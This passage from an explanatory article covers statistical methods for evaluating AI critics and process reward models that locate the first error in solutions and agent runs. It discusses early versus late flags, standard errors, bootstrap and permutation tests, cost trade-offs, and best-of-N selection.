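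The difference is larger when an agent resumes work from the flagged step. An early flag makes it repeat some good work, while a late one leaves the mistake in the history it builds on. Liang and colleagues tested repairs on 213 failed runs by the model Kimi-K2.6. Restarting from scratch fixed 20 of them. Resuming from the step SearchAuditor flagged fixed 12 with only a general hint to reconsider, and 37 with SearchAuditor's specific advice. Liang and colleagues attribute the poor result of the general hint to the flawed history the resumed agent inherits. They did not compare early and late flags, so this is only indirect evidence that late flags do more harm.

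Early flags cause their own problems. When a critic monitors a live run, a flag before the error interrupts work that is still sound. If developers use the critic's answers as training labels, an early flag mislabels good steps as bad, while a late flag leaves the first error labeled as good.

Several teams report that critics tend to pick a step after the first error. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Broke the System?* that judges often blame the agents that retrieve or verify information near the end of a run, where earlier mistakes first become visible. Zhu and colleagues counter this tendency by adding a small bonus for earlier steps to StepFinder's scores. Without the bonus, exact accuracy falls from 29.63% to 26.98% on the short runs and from 22.99% to 20.11% on the hand-crafted ones. Some of the gain from the bonus may come from learning where the labels usually fall.

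A critic that names a step after the first error may also be answering a different question well. Bi and colleagues built a system that looks for the failure that best explains the bad outcome, whereas Who&When generally marks the first mistake. They examined their system's answers with GPT-5.1 and found that many pointed to a later step in the same chain of events, such as submitting the wrong answer. A distance score counts these answers as errors of location, even though the critic found the right chain.

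An evaluator who considers late flags worse can use an asymmetric window, for example one that accepts flags up to two steps early but none that are late. Early flags still need some penalty, or a critic could avoid being late by naming step 0 in every solution. An evaluator can also report the share of flawed solutions in which the critic flagged too early, at the right step, too late or not at all, which avoids setting penalties in advance. Reporting how many flags fell at each distance before and after the error lets readers apply any window.

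## Comparing critics and choosing a score for a given use

When two critics are tested on the same solutions, their scores will differ partly by chance, because each would have scored differently on another sample. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The choice of critic also depends on its use, since a false alarm may take up ten minutes of a reviewer's time in one setting and cause a correct solution to be thrown out in another.

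### The standard error of the harmonic mean

If the solutions are independent, an accuracy of p measured on n of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Multiplying this by the slope of the harmonic mean in that accuracy shows how much uncertainty the accuracy adds to the score. The flawed and correct solutions are separate groups, so their contributions add as squares:

SE(H) ≈ √[s_err² × A_err(1 − A_err)/n_err + s_cor² × A_cor(1 − A_cor)/n_cor]

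Here n_err and n_cor are the group sizes, and the slopes derived earlier are s_err = 2A_cor²/(A_err + A_cor)² and s_cor = 2A_err²/(A_err + A_cor)². For GPT-4o on ProcessBench's GSM8K subset, where it scored 79.2, the calculation is:

| | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions | 207 | 193 |
| Accuracy | 0.700 | 0.912 |
| Standard error of the accuracy | 0.032 | 0.020 |
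| Slope | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Contribution to the score's standard error | 0.020 | 0.008 |

The standard error of the score is √(0.020² + 0.008²) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 75 to 83.5. The scores of Qwen2.5-72B (76.2) and Llama-3.3-70B (82.9) both fall inside it. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many solutions.

The average over ProcessBench's four subsets is more precise. Its standard error is one quarter of the square root of the sum of the subsets' squared standard errors, which comes to 0.9 points for GPT-4o and 1.0 for Qwen2.5-72B. Their averages of 61.9 and 61.2 differ by 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 treating the scores as independent, so the averages do not show which critic is better. The critics do behave differently, since GPT-4o raised about four times as many false alarms as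 Qwen2.5-72B, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

These intervals cover only chance variation in which solutions the benchmark contains, not wrong labels or the effects of prompts, thresholds and decoding. Differences in how teams run a critic can change its score more than that chance variation does, as the 5.4-point spread in Llama-3.3-70B's averages showed.

### Why 42 correct solutions can dominate the error

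*Hard2Verify* has 158 flawed solutions and only 42 correct ones, so A_cor is much less certain than A_err for a critic that is equally accurate on both. Dividing the variance that the correct solutions contribute by the variance from the flawed ones gives

(A_err/A_cor)³ × (1 − A_cor)/(1 − A_err) × n_err/n_cor

When the two accuracies are equal, this reduces to the ratio of the group sizes, 158/42 ≈ 3.8. The table applies the formulas to three critics that Hard2Verify asked for the index of the first error.

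| Critic | A_err (%) | A_cor (%) | Harmonic mean | Standard error | Share of variance from the 42 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 69.7 | 3.4 | 52% |
| o4-mini | 41.8 | 92.9 | 57.6 | 3.8 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 4.3 | 79% |

About a fifth of the solutions produce about four-fifths of the variance in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. A benchmark of the same size with 100 solutions in each group would cut the score's standard error from 4.3 to 3.5 points. The smaller group adds little variance to o4-mini's score, because o4-mini's A_cor is so much higher than its A_err that a change in A_cor barely moves the score.

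The formula also becomes unreliable in small groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies and counted how often the usual intervals contained them. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula is especially misleading near 0% or 100%. Llama-3.3-70B passed 41 of Hard2Verify's 42 correct solutions, which gives an interval from 93% to an impossible 102%. If it had passed all 42, the interval would have had zero width.

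Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, which stay between 0% and 100%, or Bayesian ones. The Wilson interval for 41 out of 42 runs from 88% to just under 100%. For the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which apparently passed 10 of 18 correct solutions, the interval runs from 34% to 75%.

A Wilson interval applies to a single proportion, so it works for A_err or A_cor but not for their harmonic mean, H. The Bayesian method also works for H. Starting from a uniform prior, the evaluator draws A_err from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + exact hits and 1 + failures on flawed solutions, and A_cor from one with parameters 1 + correct passes and 1 + false alarms. Each pair of draws gives one value of H, and the interval is the middle 95% of many such values.

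### Bootstraps and paired tests

A bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling the test set. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, the evaluator draws 207 flawed solutions at random from the original 207, putting each one back after drawing it, and does the same with the 193 correct ones. The evaluator then calculates H, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results.

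Resampling the groups separately keeps their sizes as the benchmark's builders set them. If the evaluator pooled the groups, the number of correct solutions would vary between resamples. In the earlier set of 41 solutions, where only four were correct, about 1.5% of pooled resamples would contain no correct solution and so would have no score. Separate resampling does not fix the problem of small groups, though. If a critic passed all 42 correct solutions, it will pass every resampled one too. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals, like the usual ones, are too narrow for small samples.

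Hard2Verify's 200 solutions come from only 80 problems. If a problem is confusing, a critic may fail on all of its solutions, so the 200 solutions carry less information than 200 independent ones would. The evaluator can resample problems instead of solutions, keeping all the solutions to each problem drawn, but the group sizes can then vary. *SCOPE* (2026), which trains AI agents on their critical steps, uses this kind of bootstrap over groups of tasks to compute its error bars.

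When two critics read the same solutions, the evaluator should compare them solution by solution. Suppose b₁ flawed solutions are ones on which only the first critic names the right step, and b₂ are ones on which only the second does. With n flawed solutions, the difference in A_err is (b₁ − b₂)/n, and its standard error is

√[b₁ + b₂ − (b₁ − b₂)²/n] / n

Only solutions that one critic gets right and the other gets wrong help show which critic is better. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 located 99 of the 158 first errors and gpt-oss-120B located 78, a difference of 13.3 points. If GPT-5 found every error that gpt-oss-120B did, the standard error is 2.7 points and the difference is almost five times as large. If the two critics found as few of the same errors as possible, the standard error is 7.4 points and the difference could well be due to chance. Treating the critics as independent gives a standard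 error of 5.5 points. The published percentages don't show how many errors both critics found, so researchers should release each critic's answer to every solution.

A paired bootstrap can also compare two critics on the harmonic mean. In each resample, the evaluator scores both critics on the same drawn solutions and records the difference in their harmonic means. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses this method to test whether an updated agent performs worse than the previous version.

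A permutation test assumes that two critics are equally good. For each solution, the evaluator swaps their answers with probability one half, then recalculates the difference in H. After many such shuffles, the p-value is the share that produced a difference at least as large as the observed one. Naagarajan and Streif use a paired permutation test to compare a method with the best positional rule. Anyone comparing dozens of critics also needs a correction for multiple tests, because luck has probably raised the top critic's score.

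### Two tied critics on 1,000 solutions

Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B both score 46.7 on OlympiadBench, but Llama-3.3-70B has an A_err of 31.0% and an A_cor of 94.1%, while Llama-3.1-70B has an A_err of 35.1% and an A_cor of 69.9%. Suppose someone runs both on 1,000 solutions, only 50 of which are flawed, and these rates still hold.

| | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hits, of 50 | 15 or 16 | 17 or 18 |
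| False alarms, of 950 | 56 | 286 |

Llama-3.1-70B finds about two more errors and raises 230 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. If a stream of work contains F flawed and C correct solutions, and the critic's detection rate is D, the total cost is

F × [(1 − D) × m + (D − A_err) × w] + C × (1 − A_cor) × a

where m is the cost of a missed error, w the cost of a flag on the wrong step and a the cost of a false alarm.

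If a misplaced flag is as bad as a missed error, w equals m and the detection rate doesn't affect the comparison. Llama-3.1-70B then lowers the total penalty by 50 × 0.041 = 2.05 times m and raises it by 950 × 0.242 ≈ 230 times a, so it is the better choice only if a missed error is more than about 112 times as bad as a false alarm. On OlympiadBench's own mix of 661 flawed and 339 correct solutions, that threshold falls to about three. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Llama-3.1-70B is the better choice when more than about 37% of solutions are flawed.

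### Sending work to reviewers

For a reviewer who rereads every flagged solution from the start, a flag on the wrong step is nearly as useful as one on the right step, so w is close to zero and the detection rate matters more than A_err. Zheng and colleagues did not publish detection rates, so suppose they are 50% for Llama-3.3-70B and 70% for Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.1-70B then catches ten more flawed solutions but raises 230 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed error is worse than 23 false alarms, instead of 112.

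Two other options are to use no critic or to review every solution. The table shows the cheapest option for the same 1,000 solutions, assuming reviewers find every error in the solutions they read.

| Cost of a missed error, in false alarms | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | No critic and no review |
| 2.2 to 23 | Llama-3.3-70B |
| 23 to 44 | Llama-3.1-70B |
| Above 44 | Review all 1,000 solutions |

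Even the better filter, Llama-3.3-70B, would waste most reviews, because only 25 of the 81 solutions it would flag were flawed. Naagarajan and Streif similarly conclude that most alarms from monitors of AI agents are false when failures are rare, so they recommend using a monitor to rank runs for review. Someone who can read 50 solutions a day would then want to know how many of the 50 most suspicious are flawed, which none of the scores described so far measures.

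Recent models can also report mistakes in too many successful runs to work as filters. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, mixed ten successful runs by a coding agent into a set of failed ones. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of the ten, GPT-5.5 in four and o3 in three. A human annotator reported a mistake in one, and Claude Opus 5.5, given the same instructions as the annotator, in none. Some of the reported mistakes may be real ones that the agent later repaired. Ten runs is also a small sample, and the Wilson interval for eight out of ten is 49% to 94%.

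Guo and colleagues give some evidence that step-level criticism saves people time. Their system evaluates each step of an agent's run and traces a failure back to the step that caused it. During a four-month pilot with 18 engineers, the median time to find a root cause fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes. The system also added automated testing and a structured record of each run, so the critic's accuracy may explain only part of the saving. Of the 23 regressions the system reported, eight were genuine, 12 were borderline and three were false.

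The results also suggest that a cheaper critic may be good enough for detection. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered the share of failing steps caught from 89% to 83% and the share of root causes correctly identified from 72% to 65%.

### Restarting from the flagged step

When a program automatically discards everything from the flagged step onward and lets the model try again, a false alarm puts a correct solution at risk. Suppose a restart fixes a wrong solution half the time if the flag marks the first error exactly, and never if the flag is misplaced. Suppose also that a correct solution stays correct after 95% of restarts. On the 1,000 solutions, Llama-3.3-70B would repair about eight and spoil about three, a net gain of five. Llama-3.1-70B would repair about nine and spoil about 14, leaving fewer correct solutions than before.

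The usefulness of an exact hit depends on whether the solution could still have succeeded just before the labelled step. Shen and colleagues measured this on 47 failed runs by a coding agent that uses the model Qwen3.6-27B. They resumed each run from many points, about 331 times in total, and recorded how often the agent then passed the task's tests. The resulting curve for each run starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero.

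Four OpenAI models also read the runs and named the first mistake, giving 162 labels. The table shows where these labels fell relative to the largest drop in the curve.

| Position of the label | Labels |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 |
| At the largest drop | 7 |
| After it, while the agent could still recover | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |

The point of no return is the step from which the agent's chance of success stayed below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point tested. Resuming just before one of the last 43 labels would therefore rarely help. This supports the earlier suggestion that late flags do more harm than early ones when an agent resumes its work.

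The agent's success rate did not drop at 64 of the 95 labelled steps that Shen and colleagues tested directly. Those labels may still be correct, because the success rate before a step already reflects what the agent usually does next. If the agent makes the same mistake nearly every time, the rate is low both before and after the mistake. The label may then correctly identify the first error but still be a poor place to resume. The success rate also did not drop at five of the ten steps tested from the human annotator's labels, so a critic that matched human labels perfectly could still pick unhelpful restart points.

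Shen and colleagues also tested a different policy, which abandons the run at a chosen step and restarts from scratch with the steps left in the budget. Choosing that step from the measured curves raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while using the step a judge had labelled lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. Measuring the curves took hundreds of reruns per failure, so 0.57 indicates how much good timing can help more than it indicates what a critic could achieve today.

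### Ranking candidate solutions

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to one problem, a critic scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores within each problem matters. A process reward model that scores every step too low would raise many false alarms at a threshold of 0.5, yet it could still rank the solutions perfectly. A critic that returns only a step number cannot rank the solutions it accepts, though an evaluator could sample it several times per solution and rank the solutions by how often it answers −1.

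The evaluator must also combine the step scores into one score for the solution. The scores for Ana's four steps were 0.90, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.60. Their product is 0.065, their minimum is 0.30 and the last is 0.60, and a different candidate could score highest under each rule. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the product for three of the process reward models it compares and the minimum for the other three, following the papers that introduced those models.

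### Does a higher score predict better selection?

Zheng and colleagues argued that best-of-N results show little about how well a critic judges individual steps and depend heavily on the model that writes the candidates. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same team at Alibaba, compared the two kinds of test. The team trained process reward models on labels from different sources. Each model then picked the best of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each problem in seven sets, and the team averaged how often the chosen answer was right.

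| Source of the training labels | Training samples | Best of eight (%) | ProcessBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgements | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Monte Carlo estimation has a model finish the solution eight times from a given step, and labels the step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. The two tests rank these three models in opposite orders.

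The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The best-of-eight results span only one point, and about 70% of that comes from Minerva Math, where the Monte Carlo model leads the human-label model by 4.8 points. On OlympiadBench, the human-label model is slightly ahead. All three models also score below the 66.2% that a majority vote over the eight answers gets without a critic. However, the gap might have been wider with a selection rule suited to each model. The table uses the product of step scores to rank candidates, but Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on Monte Carlo labels select better by the last step's score.

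They suggest several reasons why the tests could give different results. Best-of-N checks only the final answer, so a critic can't raise its score by rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step, and it lowers its score if it then picks a solution with a wrong answer. Many process reward models rarely notice such wrong steps. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, Skywork-PRM-7B found the first error 27.8% of the time, averaged over subsets, and the team's own Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B found it 58.1% of the time. Some models also seem to judge mainly the answer, since four of them each gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions.

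Results on the two tests correlate more strongly over a wider range of models. Zhang and colleagues publish both results for 12 reward models, and the correlation is about 0.70. It falls to about 0.31 without the two models the team released, which score 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench and also select well. Both figures are rough because there are only 12 models, and several share training data or a base model. Even if the models were independent, a 95% interval for the 0.70 figure would run from about 0.2 to 0.9.

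Individual pairs show how little one score can reveal about the other:

| Reward model | ProcessBench average | Best of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 38.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 69.3 |

Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B is an outcome reward model, trained to give one score to a whole solution. It selects solutions almost as well as the best process reward model, although its ProcessBench score is half as high. Selecting solutions requires a critic to identify right answers, which it can do without locating the first error in a wrong solution.

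Fan and colleagues (2026) found that critics that judge the outcomes of agents' runs well also tend to judge single steps well, and that adding step scores to outcome scores improved best-of-N selection. Step judgements therefore contain useful extra information, but these results don't show that a gain of a few points in first-error accuracy would improve selection. A large lead on ProcessBench is some reason to expect a better selector, but a small lead can't replace testing the critic on the task it will do.

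### What a result should state

Someone reporting a critic's score should give the details below. The examples come from GPT-4o's result on GSM8K unless another critic is named.

- Both accuracies, with counts. GPT-4o located the first error in 145 of 207 flawed solutions (70.0%) and passed 176 of 193 correct ones (91.2%).
- The detection rate. Zheng and colleagues do not give it, so a reader cannot tell how many of GPT-4o's 62 failures on flawed solutions were missed errors and how many were misplaced flags.
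- The size of each group in every subset, and the number of separate problems behind it.
- The source of any threshold, including the score it maximized. GPT-4o needs no threshold. *Hard2Verify* chose one for each process reward model by combining its scores on three tasks, so the threshold may not be the best one for finding the first error.
- The prompt and the decoding method. GPT-4o gave one greedy answer per solution, in the form of a step number.
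- The number of unreadable answers and how the evaluator counted them. *SCOPE* reports the share of outputs in the required format as a separate figure.
- The score of a content-blind rule on the same solutions. A guesser that flags at the best rate and always names step 1 gets 23.7, against GPT-4o's 79.2.
- An interval and the method behind it, such as 75 to 83.5 from the standard-error formula. A claim that one critic beats another also needs a paired interval or test on the difference.
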